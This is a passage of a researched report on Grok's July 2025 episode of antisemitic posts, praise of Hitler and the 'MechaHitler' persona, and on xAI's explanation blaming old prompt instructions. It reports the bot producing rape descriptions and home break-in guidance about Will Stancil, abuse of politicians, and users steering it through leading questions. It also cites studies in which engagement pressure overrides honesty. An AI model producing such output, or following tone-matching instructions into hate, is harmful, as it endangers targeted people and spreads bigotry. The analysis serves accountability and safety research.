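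According to heise online, Grok's answers swung sharply left just after the antisemitic posts, when xAI made a first repair, and then back to the right within days. On 8 July, Grok said that the number of genders was "potentially infinite". By 11 July, it was calling that idea "subjective fluff" and saying there were two. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of what users think about system prompts, reproduces several edits that xAI made to Grok's prompt within one week. In one, xAI told the model that its answers must not come from the stated beliefs of "past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI".

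Musk sometimes announced a correction before it appeared. When Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, he said he would "fix that by morning". Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, a favourite concern of his. Here & Now presents this as part of the shift that the Times tracked.

The published accounts of the test leave unclear which model answered the prompts. xAI replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on 9 July. If the Times ran every prompt on one model, the differences come from the prompts alone, but that model may not be the one that was live in early July. If it changed models, the results for 11 July reflect both the new instructions and the new model. This matters less for the comparison between May and 6 July, because both prompts date from the Grok 3 period. However, the 6 July prompt was not exactly what the bot was using when it praised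 Hitler, because by xAI's account the appended instructions were added to it late on 7 July.

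## What did Grok post in early July 2025?

The trouble began on Saturday 5 July, the day after Musk said that xAI had improved Grok, when an X user wrote that enjoying films becomes almost impossible "once you know". Another user tagged Grok and asked, "once I know what?"

### The Hollywood thread, 5 and 6 July

Grok filled in the blank with a list of complaints about Hollywood, including anti-white stereotypes and forced diversity. Fast Company (2025) and Know Your Meme's *MechaHitler (Grok)* date that reply to the Saturday. *No, Grok, No*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduced the rest of the thread four days later. A third user asked whether this was true, and Grok said it was. A fourth asked whether "a particular group" ran Hollywood and injected these themes. Grok said yes and named Jewish executives, then offered theories about their motives when the same user asked for them.

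thezvi noted that a very charitable reader could treat these answers as reports of what critics say. That works for the claim that Jewish executives shape what films contain, which Grok attributed to critics. It doesn't work for the claim that they dominate the big studios, which Grok made in its own voice after agreeing with the question.

In June, according to the technology site eWeek, Grok had taken the opposite view, posting that many factors shape what the media produce and that claims of "Jewish control" are antisemitic. The news network MS NOW cites a similar finding by NBC News. The contrast suggests that Grok had changed, but it rests on single answers, and the July question already assumed that some group was corrupting films.

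The Forward's *Calling itself ‘MechaHitler,’ Elon Musk’s AI tool spreads antisemitic conspiracies* dates the remark about Jewish executives to Sunday 6 July, so the follow-up questions may have come a day after the first reply. Grok told one user that the complaints were "substantiated by extensive critiques" and told another what critics "substantiate". Both answers echo the condition in the "politically incorrect" line, so the bot may already have been running that line before xAI published it that evening, though "substantiate" is too common a word to prove it.

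MS NOW also reports that when a user asked for evidence that Musk had dealt with Jeffrey Epstein, the late financier and convicted sex offender, Grok answered in the first person, as if it were Musk. The reply, which later disappeared, has no obvious link to the antisemitic posts.

### "Cindy Steinberg", the morning of 8 July

According to xAI, the added instructions reached Grok at about 2 a.m. Eastern time on Tuesday 8 July. That morning a user posted a screenshot of a TikTok video in which a woman reacts to a crude comment about women in the army. Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s Grok Gets Extremely Anti-Semitic After Latest Update* reports that someone then tagged Grok and asked only, "Who is this lady?"

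Grok replied that the woman was Cindy Steinberg, a radical leftist who was celebrating the deaths of white children in the recent Texas floods. It then added, "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say." Antisemites use "every damn time" as a stock response to Jewish surnames. The question had not mentioned Jews, surnames or the floods.

The identification was also wrong. Michigan Public found what appears to be the same video posted on TikTok in 2021, four years before the floods, and the woman in it appeared to have no connection to the X account that Grok tagged. That account, under the name Cindy Steinberg, had called children who died at a Christian summer camp "future fascists", but it was a troll account. Fox Business' *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, goes on antisemitic tirade* describes it as the work of antisemites who had invented a Jewish woman to stir up hatred of Jews.

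A flood of antisemitic abuse aimed at the Steinberg account may explain why Grok went from a soldier to a troll. Newser's *Musk's Chatbot Begins Calling Itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), which summarises Rolling Stone's reporting, says the bot had apparently absorbed this abuse. This is plausible, because Grok searches posts on X and many of those posts would have contained both the name and the slur. If so, Grok raised the subject without prompting from the person who asked, but it probably copied the content from other users. Nobody outside xAI can check this without a log of what the bot retrieved.

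When users asked what it meant, Grok replied that radical leftists often have Ashkenazi surnames (those of Jews with roots in central and eastern Europe) and called this an "empirical observation". In another reply it listed Shapiro, Goldstein and Cohen as further examples. PinkNews' *Musk’s AI firm forced to delete chatbot posts after Grok rebrands itself* quotes a slightly softer version, in which Grok wrote that the pattern held "Not every time, but enough to raise eyebrows".

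When one user asked what had changed, Grok replied that "Elon's recent tweaks" had turned down its "woke filters", according to The Hill's *Musk AI firm deleting antisemitic Grok posts*. Many people shared that post as a confession, but The Forward pointed out that it may only have been a guess.

### Hitler and "MechaHitler"

Far-right users soon noticed. Andrew Torba, who founded Gab, a social network popular with extremists, wrote "Incredible things are happening". Under his post, a user asked Grok which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with "this problem". Grok named Adolf Hitler, "no question", and said he would "spot the pattern".

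Reporters disagree about what "this problem" meant. Michigan Public takes it to mean Jewish people, while The Forward takes it to mean hatred of white people. Grok's reply mentioned "anti-white hate", which fits the second reading, but its answer suited the first. When another user asked why Hitler would be effective, Grok described rounding people up, stripping them of their rights and killing them in camps, and presented this as a strength, according to a New York Times report that Czopek cites.

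Grok gave similar answers to other questions. Zahn, a reporter for ABC News, writes that when a user asked on the same Tuesday whether any individuals control the government, Grok pointed to a group with about 2% of the population, roughly the Jewish share in the United States. *Grok, Garcia, and Liability for Rogue AI*, a 2025 article on a University of Minnesota law journal's site, quotes a reply in which the bot said that if it could worship any deity, it would be Hitler. The conditional wording suggests that a user had asked Grok which god it would choose.

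The name "MechaHitler" comes from the video game Wolfenstein 3D, in which the player fights a Hitler in robotic armour. Users had a larger part in Grok's use of the name than many headlines implied. The Intercept (2025) also wrote that Grok "gave itself" the name, but Know Your Meme reports that most of the MechaHitler posts were replies under a user's joke that Musk would come to his senses and "find he made MechaHitler". We can't tell from the joke who used the name first, because its author may have been reacting to something Grok had already written.

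thezvi discusses a different exchange, in which the bot had to choose between "MechaHitler" and "Gigajew". Anna Salamon, whose post the blog quotes, had spent ten minutes looking through Grok's replies and thought it unfair to say that it had proclaimed itself MechaHitler. thezvi called the phrase "a bit of a stretch, but only a bit". Other chatbots would not have fallen for the trick, the blog argues, and Grok could simply have picked the other name. Instead it praised its choice as "efficient, unyielding". The user forced a choice between two bad options, but the enthusiasm was Grok's.

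After the name "MechaHitler" caught on, Grok used it freely. One widely shared screenshot shows it opening a reply with "Yo, MechaHitler here". Grok later told users that the name had been "pure satire".

Grok's extreme replies clustered in threads where someone had already mentioned Jews, white people or the far right, or where its search had probably found such material. In other replies during the same days, it was still telling users that Trump had gutted the National Weather Service and that people had died as a result, according to thezvi.

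### Will Stancil, Donald Tusk and President Erdoğan

Some users stopped asking Grok for opinions and used it to attack people. Their main target was Will Stancil, a lawyer and left-wing political commentator in Minnesota, who had been posting about the change in Grok that day. Know Your Meme's *Grok Will Stancil Rape Threats / Lawsuit* (2025) gives the order of events. One user asked Grok whether Stancil had been accused of rape many times. Stancil joined the thread to ask why Grok's replies now ended with smug remarks such as "Truth hurts". Another user said Stancil was losing an argument with a chatbot, and Grok replied in the same tone and asked, "Who's next for a roast?"

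Users' requests to roast Stancil turned into requests for descriptions of raping him, and Grok supplied them. Another user asked how to break into his home. According to The Independent, Grok gave detailed instructions, suggested tools and guessed when Stancil was likely to be asleep. These instructions could have helped someone hurt him. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Minnesota political analyst Will Stancil faces disturbing threats from X chatbot Grok* (2025) noted that a gunman had killed a Minnesota lawmaker only weeks earlier.

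Stancil said he had counted hundreds of such posts by the end of the day, including one that described his murder with an axe. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, Grok used to refuse such prompts, and Stancil found the people asking the questions more unnerving than the answers.

In Polish, the bot wrote obscene attacks on the prime minister, Donald Tusk, calling him a traitor who had sold the country to Germany and the European Union. It also insulted Pope John Paul II and politicians from Law and Justice, the main opposition party. In Turkish, it abused President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, his late mother and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the republic. Both governments reacted within days. What users wrote to the bot in these exchanges is less well documented than in Stancil's case. But its Polish targets included rival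 parties and the Church, which is easier to explain if it was following each user's lead than if it had a political line of its own.

### How many posts of each kind are on record

The documented posts fall into three kinds, according to how much the user contributed. In some, Grok made a hateful claim that nobody had asked for. In others, it made such a claim in response to a leading question. In the rest, users deliberately tried to get it to produce abuse, and it did.

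| Kind of post | Examples on record | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Grok introduced the claim | One clear antisemitic case, the first reply about "Cindy Steinberg". The first Hollywood reply is a milder example. | What the bot had read before it answered |
| A leading question invited the claim | Six exchanges: who runs Hollywood, their motives, the best historical figure for "this problem", why Hitler would be effective, who controls the government, and the choice of "MechaHitler" | Whether the screenshots show everything the user sent |
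| Users set out to extract abuse | Hundreds of posts about Stancil, by his own count. A Turkish court ordered the removal of 50 posts, and several Polish ones survive in press reports. | What users asked for in Polish and Turkish |

The count includes only exchanges for which published reports describe the user's question, so the true totals are certainly higher. Some cases are also hard to classify. Grok's explanations of the Steinberg remark answered fair questions about a claim it had already made, so they belong with the first reply. In the Stancil thread, users asked for the abuse, but Grok had invited them to.

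The Steinberg reply matters, even though it is a single case, because it doesn't fit Musk's complaint that Grok was too compliant. That complaint describes the Stancil posts well and the Hitler answers fairly well, but in the Steinberg exchange the user asked who a woman was, and Grok added a remark about her surname that the user hadn't asked for.

Nobody can say how common these posts were, because no complete archive of Grok's replies from those days is public. *Asking Grok* (2026), a study of how people use the bot, collected 452,045 replies, but they end on 28 May 2025. Mei and colleagues' sample begins in mid-August. *Asking Grok* also excluded any exchange missing its prompt or reply, for instance because someone had deleted one of them. A similar sample of July, taken after xAI's clean-up, would have lost many of the relevant posts.

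If Grok was as active in early July as in late August, it wrote about 400,000 replies in the 16 hours that the appended instructions were in place. Even 1,000 abusive posts would be only 0.25% of that total. The rate would be much higher in hostile threads, and the low overall share doesn't lessen the harm to Stancil.

The surviving screenshots are also a biased selection, because people share the worst replies and users could try as often as they liked to get one, as thezvi acknowledges. A message to Grok can also contain invisible instructions that the model reads but a screenshot doesn't show. Some Reddit users suggested that such instructions explained the whole episode. Know Your Meme notes the objection that they don't account for how widespread the erratic posts were. They could still explain some individual examples.

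### The deletions and the shutdown

xAI later said that it noticed "undesired responses" on the morning of 8 July and began investigating at once, according to the statement that Willison reproduces. If it meant morning in California, where the company is based, the appended instructions stayed live for at least three more hours. They ended, by its own account of the 16 hours, at about 6 p.m. Eastern time.

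Around that time, Grok's account condemned "Nazism and Hitler unequivocally", Czopek reports. At about 7 p.m. it announced that it was working to remove "inappropriate posts". By then xAI was deleting them, including the Steinberg reply, according to CBS News' *Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot on X, posts antisemitic comments, later deleted*. But on Wednesday morning, The Independent found that posts about breaking into Stancil's home were still online.

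Users also saw Grok's replies stop in stages. It first stopped writing text and answered with pictures, some of which contained words that it seemed to be using to reply. Then the pictures stopped too. Michigan Public reported that the text replies ended in the afternoon, while other accounts say the evening. Time zones may explain the difference.

According to all the reports thezvi had seen, Grok's private chat had never behaved like the public bot. On Wednesday morning The Forward asked Grok the question about the 20th century again, and it named Nelson Mandela as the leading candidate. That answer probably came from the private version, so it doesn't show that xAI had fixed the bot on X. When The Forward's reporter asked the private chatbot why Grok had made the antisemitic claims, it said it could not analyse the post because critical content was "deleted or protected".

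## What did xAI say went wrong, and does the evidence bear it out?

xAI published its explanation late on Friday 11 July, Pacific time, four days after the change it blamed. It posted the text from Grok's own account, so readers had to work out who had written it. Willison credited his copy to "@grok, presumably trying to explain Mecha-Hitler". Maginative (2025), a technology news site, thought it was an official company statement. That is more likely, given how much it contains about xAI's internal systems.

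According to xAI, a code change mistakenly added retired instructions to Grok's prompt, and some of them made it copy hateful content from X. This explains the posts of 8 July fairly well, but not those of 5 and 6 July. xAI also gave no results from the experiments behind its explanation.

### The code change and the eleven instructions

xAI (2025) dated the fault to about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July, when it updated software that does its work before a request reaches the bot. The update pulled in "deprecated" instructions, a programmers' term for old material that stays in a system although nobody should be using it. xAI disabled the bot at 3:13 p.m. the next day, a little over 16 hours later.

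The update added eleven instructions. Several were harmless, routine rules that the bot should answer in the language of the post, leave out links, make no promises to users and admit when it was guessing. Others described a character, a "maximally based" truth-seeker that could joke when appropriate and did not defer blindly to the media. The rest covered how to join a conversation, for instance by mentioning related news and avoiding obvious remarks.

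To find out which of these had done the damage, xAI used ablation, which means removing one component at a time to see which one causes an effect. In this case, engineers would run the bot on a thread that had gone wrong, delete one instruction and run it again. If the abusive replies stop, the deleted line was helping to cause them. xAI said that its experiments had identified three lines:

- one telling the bot to speak plainly, without fear of offending people who are "politically correct";
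- one telling it to work out a post's tone, context and language and to match them in its reply;
- one telling it to answer as a person would and stay engaging, without repeating what the post had already said.

xAI described the effects mostly as a group. The lines led the bot to "ignore its core values in certain circumstances" to keep the user engaged, and to reinforce hateful views already present in the thread. It traced only one effect to a single line: the instruction about tone made the bot put agreement with earlier posts ahead of answering responsibly or refusing.

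The thread under Andrew Torba's post shows how this could work. A far-right audience was enjoying Grok's remarks, and somebody asked which historical figure should deal with "this problem". The instruction about tone pushed Grok toward the audience's mood. A flat refusal would not have been human or engaging, and the line about offending people weakened one obvious reason for holding back. The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames "user prompts" for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts* reports a similar finding by NBC News, that Grok responded approvingly to antisemitic memes and Hitler emojis.

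xAI didn't blame the instruction about news, but it may have mattered too. If a news event was related to the post, it told the bot, "you must mention it". When a user asked who the woman in a screenshot was, Grok gave a wrong name and brought up the Texas floods, which the question hadn't mentioned. A bot with a standing order to find a news angle might well do that. The same reply ignored the instruction to flag guesses, so the bot was evidently following some of the eleven lines and not others.

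### What the ablations leave open

xAI did not say how many threads it had tested, how many times it had run each one or how far the rate of bad replies fell when it removed a line. Because the bot picks its words partly by chance, a handful of runs could easily point to the wrong instruction.

xAI also didn't say whether it had tried removing the lines it had added deliberately on 6 July. The faulty update appended the old instructions to the prompt, so the published "politically incorrect" line was presumably still there. Suppose Grok praised Hitler only when its prompt contained both that line and the one about offending people. Removing either would stop the posts. An engineer who tested only the old instructions would find that the line about offending people was necessary, but wouldn't learn that the "politically incorrect" line was necessary too.

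To separate the effects of the two lines, one could run the same threads with neither line, with each line alone, and with both, and compare how often the bot turns abusive. xAI may have done this, but it mentioned no such comparison.

Outsiders could repeat part of the work by putting the eleven instructions back into Grok, now that xAI has released them. The New York Times had done this with xAI's published prompts, The Decoder reported. The method wouldn't reproduce everything, because outsiders lack the posts that Grok's searches had retrieved and the software that assembled the prompt.

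xAI also described its usual checks. Before it connects a new model to the bot, it evaluates the model alone. It then tests the whole system, including the bot's prompt and tools, against the range of personas found on X, and staff deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour, which engineers call red-teaming. But on xAI's account the fault of 7 July came from neither a new model nor a deliberate edit to the prompt. It came from code that fed the prompt. xAI did not say whether that update went through the checks, so either they missed the fault or nobody ran them on this kind of change.

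In May, xAI had promised to review prompt changes, but that review may have had the same gap. A reviewer who reads only the prompt file will not notice a change to another program that later adds text to the prompt.

### The repairs, and two that xAI left out

In the statement, xAI said it had deleted the old instructions and rebuilt the surrounding system. It said it had also simulated the posts and threads that triggered the behavior, to confirm that they no longer did, and added new monitoring and new steps before release. It promised to publish the bot's new prompt.

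Grok was back on X by the time Engadget covered the apology. When a user complained that xAI had lobotomised it, Grok replied that the company had fixed a bug that had made it "an unwitting echo for extremist posts". That reply closely follows xAI's wording, and Grok could have taken it from the company's post, so it doesn't confirm xAI's explanation.

Two other changes are missing from xAI's list. On the evening of 8 July, it announced that it was taking action to ban hate speech before Grok posts it, and it removed the "politically incorrect" line from the published prompt. Grok 4 also launched before the apology, and BusinessGhana describes the account on X as running on that model.

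By mid-July, xAI had removed the old instructions, changed the published ones, announced some kind of block on hate speech and probably replaced the model. If the bot behaved better afterwards, that doesn't show which change was responsible. The company's simulations could have separated their effects, but xAI did not publish the results.

### Musk's two explanations

Musk had written on 9 July that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts" and "Too eager to please and be manipulated, essentially". This agrees reasonably well with xAI's later account, since a bot instructed to match people's tone and keep them engaged will tend to please them. But Musk drew attention to the users, whereas xAI said that its own instructions had made the bot easy to manipulate. Even so, xAI gave "increased abusive usage" as its reason for switching the bot off.

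Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University who founded Twitter's applied science team, thought Musk was partly right. He said in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that developers find it hard to guard fully against users trying to trick a model, but that such tricks didn't explain all the pro-Nazi posts. Full Fact's *How to stop AI chatbots going rogue* calls Musk's explanation too simple, along with the rival view that Grok merely reflects a hateful internet. The fact-checking charity points out that an unrestrained language model will readily produce falsehoods.

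On 12 July, the same weekend as the apology, Musk gave a second explanation. He wrote that it was surprisingly hard to avoid both a "woke" chatbot and "mechahitler". He said he had spent several hours trying to fix this through the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". A foundation model is the general model that a company trains before adapting it to particular products. Musk promised that the next foundation model, V7, would be much better. The next day he complained that the internet contains far more left-wing than right-wing writing.

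xAI had just described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model". That phrase can mean two things. It may mean only that xAI had not changed the model on 7 July, and the sudden worsening of Grok's replies fits that. Or it may mean that the model had nothing to do with what Grok wrote. Musk's post contradicts the second meaning but not the first, because a change to the instructions can bring out something that the training had already put there.

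The timing of Musk's post is also odd, because if xAI had found and deleted the lines responsible, little should have been left for him to solve in the prompt. He may have been talking about Grok's politics in general, since he complained of two opposite faults in one sentence. If so, his post is weak evidence of what caused the 8 July posts, but it does show that xAI's owner thought the model itself was part of the problem.

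xAI's first reaction had pointed toward training as well. In its post on 8 July, according to Engadget, the company said that X's users helped it to "update the model where training could be improved". By the time of the apology, it was blaming only the code and the instructions.

Some outside experts also suspected that training was to blame. Messing thought a new approach to training was a more likely cause than the "politically incorrect" line. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suggested that xAI had quietly started running Grok 4 early, according to a news agency report that Value the Markets reprinted as *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*. She expected a real fix to require retraining and called filters and prompt changes "Band-Aids".

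Both spoke before xAI disclosed the old instructions. Ringer's guess about Grok 4 looks wrong, since later reporting named Grok 3 as the model behind the posts. Her view that the repair would need retraining is harder to judge. The bot returned within days, but that doesn't refute her, because it probably returned with a different model.

### The posts that came before the faulty update

Grok posted its replies about Jewish executives in Hollywood on 5 and 6 July. xAI's update went live late on 7 July, so the old instructions in it could not have caused those replies.

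xAI could answer that it was explaining a different event. It headed its statement as an account of what happened on 8 July, and the Hollywood replies were milder and came after leading questions. A chatbot might give a bad answer to a question like that with almost any prompt. But Grok had rejected the same stereotype as antisemitic in June, and the Hollywood thread began the day after Musk announced that he had improved it. What caused that change is still unproved.

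xAI's apology did not mention the rightward tilt that Fortune (2025) covered before the Hitler posts became news. That tilt looks like the intended result of the new instructions, or close to it.

Sean Goedecke, a software engineer who writes about AI, thinks Musk wanted a more right-wing Grok and that the Nazi posts went further in that direction than he intended. He compares the affair with OpenAI's release in April 2025 of a version of its GPT-4o model that agreed with almost anything, including users' delusions that they could fly. In his view, OpenAI wanted the model to make users feel good but went too far. He calls both cases failures "of degree, not of kind".

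The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* is harsher, calling xAI's explanation a flimsy excuse and blaming Musk's efforts to build his own politics into the model. It adds that xAI had released no detailed documents on how it trained Grok or controlled its behaviour, so outsiders could do little to check the company's account.

Goedecke's reading and xAI's can both be partly right. The deliberate change came first, and Grok was already drifting by 5 July. Its replies then became much worse within hours of the faulty update, which is not what we would expect from gradual drift. The faulty update also pushed Grok in the same direction as the deliberate change. xAI had once told the bot not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and its new prompt told the bot not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The two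 instructions are very similar, though the newer one includes a request for evidence.

The timing does not prove xAI's explanation, however. After Grok's remark about the surname Steinberg spread, far-right users asked it questions designed to elicit similar posts, which would have made its record look worse even if the software had not changed. Will Stancil's recollection that Grok used to refuse requests for violent posts about him is better evidence that the bot itself had changed.

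### The remark that Grok started itself

Angus Johnston, a historian who went through Grok's replies, rejected xAI's explanation. According to Samaa TV, a Pakistani news channel, he said one of the most widely shared antisemitic posts "was initiated by Grok with no previous bigoted posting" in the thread. He presumably meant Grok's sneer at the surname of "Cindy Steinberg".

xAI said the instructions made the bot reinforce hate speech "in the same X thread" and give priority to earlier posts there. That part of its account can't explain hateful replies in threads that contained no earlier hate speech.

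xAI could point to its broader claim that the old code had left the bot "susceptible to existing X user posts". Grok searches X before it answers, and CBS News reported that users thought it was drawing on far-right troll accounts. The instruction to reflect the tone of a post may have led it to copy the tone of posts it had retrieved as well. That would rescue the account, but it would also change its meaning. The danger would no longer come only from people who provoke the bot in a thread. Anyone who asked it an innocent question could receive something hateful that it had picked up elsewhere on X. Only xAI's logs could confirm it.

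Grok's behaviour afterwards is also hard to explain by imitation alone. CBS News found that Grok admitted the mistaken identification several times but kept making antisemitic comments about Steinberg, sometimes later in the same conversation. It could copy its own earlier sneering posts in the thread, but the users who corrected it were also setting a tone, and a bot that faithfully reflected tone might have followed them instead. xAI did not say why the hateful posts had more influence than the corrections.

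Engadget and The Decoder both mention other antisemitic remarks that nobody had clearly prompted, but neither describes those threads in enough detail to show whether Johnston's objection applies to them too.

### The line outsiders could not find

On 10 July, the day before the apology, Willison guessed that the lines xAI published on 6 July were the root of the problem. xAI blamed different text, including a line about offending people that Willison could not find in the history of the published prompts. Some coverage confused the two sets of instructions. The Decoder, for example, summarizing the apology, reported that the faulty prompt told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect statements. That line was in the published prompt, and xAI never named it as a cause.

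xAI could answer that it began publishing prompts only in mid-May, so anything it retired before then would be missing from the file. Part of the set supports this. The sentences telling Grok that it is "extremely skeptical" and should not defer blindly to mainstream authority also appear in the bot's published prompt from May, as *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* shows. The eleven instructions therefore do look like genuine xAI wording from some stage of the bot's development.

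They also look like instructions for a bot that replies on X, because they tell it to answer posts like a human and not to promise to write threads. Users had been able to tag Grok since March, and xAI started publishing its prompts about two months later, so it may have used the whole set in between. If it did, the old lines had presumably run for a while without leading the bot to praise Hitler, since people would probably have noticed. Something else must then have been different in July, such as the model's training, the new published lines or the number of people trying to provoke it. This objection doesn't apply if xAI never used the lines on the public bot with Grok 3. The company didn't say when the lines were in use or why it dropped them.

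xAI was also loose with its own wording. It quoted the line about political correctness in two slightly different forms, and it put quotation marks around an instruction to "follow the tone and context" that does not appear in the list. These are small slips, but readers had no file to check them against. Willison urged the company to have its public collection of prompts update automatically whenever it changed the live ones, and called the existing manual process "clearly not adequate for the job".

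### Could a few lines do this to any chatbot?

The software developer Ian Bicking thought it "very credulous" to blame a prompt at all. In a comment that Willison quoted, he argued that a small change to the instructions of other companies' models can't push them into racism, Nazism and descriptions of rape. Willison's post also includes the argument that even if the prompt did unlock the behaviour, this suggests that xAI took a much looser approach to safety than its competitors.

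Bicking wrote before xAI revealed the old instructions, but his argument applies to them as well. xAI may still have named the right trigger, but the argument suggests that the trigger only partly explains the posts, and that a better-trained model given the same eleven lines would have refused to write them.

Messing would have trained the model against hateful replies after its initial training on raw text, or run a separate program to detect and block hate speech. He said that relying on a prompt to prevent Nazi rhetoric would be like attaching a plane's wings "with duct tape". He was talking about the single published line, but the comparison applies equally to xAI's later explanation that one accidental update was enough to remove whatever had been holding the bot back.

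xAI has some possible replies. Bicking offered no test of other models, and most of them don't answer strangers in public threads where thousands of people can keep trying until something works. The update also added much more than one small tweak. And Alex Mahadevan's remark to PolitiFact about the power of a single sentence counts in the company's favour. But a shift in political slant is a long way from praise for death camps, and Mahadevan's remark doesn't establish that a sentence can carry a well-trained model that far.

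A fair comparison would give Grok 3 and several rival models the same prompt and threads, then count each model's abusive replies. If the rates were similar, xAI would have good grounds for blaming the instructions. If only Grok wrote abusive replies, the instructions would still have triggered the posts, but most of the responsibility would lie with how xAI trained the model.

### The removal and return of the "politically incorrect" line

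Michigan Public reported that xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line from its published prompt on Tuesday 8 July. *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing “woke filters”* dates the change to late that day. It quotes Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council, a pro-immigrant nonprofit, who noticed the deletion and suggested the line may have caused Grok to "become Nazi 4Chan".

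xAI said it disabled the bot at 6:13 p.m. Eastern time, so if the line was deleted late in the evening, the deletion can't have stopped the posts. The deletion does suggest that someone at the company suspected the line that night, although xAI blamed other lines three days later.

Later reports seem to contradict one another. On 11 July, The Decoder found the permission in Grok 4's prompt and noted that xAI had removed it from Grok 3's. *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of Grok 4's prompt, also contains it.

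On 15 July, xAI edited its prompts again, mainly to stop Grok 4 from searching for Musk's opinions and for memes about itself. That day, The Verge's *Grok will no longer call itself Hitler* reported that the line had been "briefly removed before being re-added in recent days". BusinessGhana reported that the update seemed to have deleted it, along with a line about a "fantastic" dry sense of humour. But MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* found the line in the prompts on GitHub after the same update.

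| Date in July 2025 | Report | Status of the line | Prompt it probably concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Michigan Public | Removed | The @grok bot, running on Grok 3 |
| 11 | The Decoder | Present for Grok 4, gone for Grok 3 | One prompt for each model |
| 13 | *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* | Present, with a stricter condition | The Grok 4 chat assistant |
| 15 | *Grok will no longer call itself Hitler* | Back after a brief removal | Not stated |
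| 15 or soon after | BusinessGhana | Apparently removed | The @grok bot, judging by the wording it quotes |
| 15 or soon after | MediaPost | Present | Grok 4, file not stated |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from people looking at different files. xAI's GitHub page includes prompts for both the chat assistant and the @grok bot. Willison links to two edits from around 15 July, each in a different file. One told Grok to answer from its own "independent analysis" and not from Musk's stated beliefs. The other told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity.

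The wording helps to match the reports to the files. The copy dated 13 July tells Grok how to answer questions about apps and subscriptions, so it belongs to the chat assistant. It includes the identity instruction but not the one about independent analysis. BusinessGhana quotes the independent-analysis line next to a passage asking for "a deep analysis" of diverse sources. That passage comes from the 6 July instructions and isn't in the chat assistant's copy.

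BusinessGhana therefore probably read the bot's prompt. Its report mistakenly treats the older passage as new and places the antisemitic posts after Grok 4's launch, but its quotations still help identify the file.

The reports best fit a sequence in which xAI removed the line from the bot's prompt on 8 July, restored it a few days later and removed it again around 15 July, while the chat assistant's prompt kept it. This assumes that The Verge meant the bot's prompt when it wrote that the line had returned. If it meant the chat assistant's, the bot may have been without the line all week, but BusinessGhana would then have been wrong to report a deletion. The reporters didn't name the files they checked. The published files also don't prove what the live bot was using, as the eleven missing instructions had just shown.

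xAI later let the chat assistant make politically incorrect claims again, but only if they were "well substantiated with empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims", which would rule out treating a list of surnames as proof. xAI also told Grok to assume that X users' opinions were biased, as well as the media. The 6 July instructions had not included that warning about X, where the bot had apparently found its material on "Cindy Steinberg". Another new instruction let Grok ignore users who tried to force a partisan answer or a particular format on a political question.

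Compared with the lines of 6 July, these edits fix weaknesses in text that xAI had deliberately written and published. xAI wouldn't have needed them if the retired instructions had been the only problem with Grok's prompt.

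## Why would an instruction about tone change what a model is willing to say?

None of the three lines that xAI blamed, on frankness, tone and engagement, asks for hatred, and a new employee given them would not read them as a request to praise Hitler. Experiments on language models suggest three ways in which a model might get there anyway:

- Instructions compete, and a line about being engaging or matching the thread can outweigh a line about being truthful.
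- Traits travel together, so a model told to offend also takes on the opinions of the people who write that way in its training text.
- The persona weakens refusal, so users can draw out things that the model would otherwise decline to write.

All three could be at work in a single reply.

Prompt experiments change the text a model reads and leave its weights alone. Training experiments change the weights through fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of new examples. Prompt experiments are the closer match for Grok's sharp turn on 8 July, which was very probably a prompt effect. Training experiments help explain the characters and opinions already stored in the weights, which the prompt's instructions acted on. They would bear more directly on the milder posts of 5 and 6 July if xAI had retrained Grok before Musk called it "improved", but the company has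 never made clear whether it did.

### Competing instructions

Developers train chatbots to prioritize the system prompt over user messages. *Control Illusion* (2025) tested this by giving models two simple conflicting instructions, such as answering only in English and answering only in French, with one in the system prompt and the other in the user's message. The models did not reliably follow the system prompt, even when the conflict was only about formatting. *IHEval* (2025), a benchmark of 3,538 test items, found that models did better when the higher-priority instruction was worded more strictly and worse when the lower-priority one was, so strict wording could outweigh an instruction's priority.

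xAI's instructions had a similar imbalance. The retired line about tone is a flat order ("Reflect that in your response"), while the 6 July request for evidence was only a condition attached to a permission. The comparison isn't exact, because *IHEval* set instructions of different rank against each other and all of xAI's lines came from the developer. That left the model with no ranking to go by. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a review of research on system prompts, reports that outputs can become much less stable when a prompt contains more guidelines or conflicting ones, or when users' messages contain certain social cues. On 8 July the @grok bot had eleven extra instructions, some of them at odds with its stated values, and a crowd egging it on.

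The instruction about tone also bypasses the usual defence against users who try to override a chatbot's rules, which is for the model to put the developer's instructions first. Here the developer itself had told the model to match the tone of strangers' posts, so a model that followed this ranking perfectly would have done so.

Models that copy people's tone can also overdo it. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) had models write replies as real social media users and scored them with Perspective API, which rates how toxic a text is. Without samples of a user's writing, the models generally stayed within their safety limits. Once the prompt included the user's past comments, toxic replies appeared, and for nearly all the models, most replies scored above the middle of the range of the user's own comments. So an instruction to reflect a hostile post may produce something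 worse than the post. These models were impersonating someone, though, whereas xAI told Grok to match the tone while speaking as itself.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences of shoppers, voters and social media users. The social media models gained 7.5% in engagement and produced 188.6% more disinformation, despite explicit instructions to stay truthful. This shows that training a model to please an audience can override a written instruction to be honest. The result is only weak evidence of how much a single phrase such as "keep it engaging" can do, because training applies that pressure thousands of times, while a prompt mentions it once.

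### Traits that travel together, in prompt experiments

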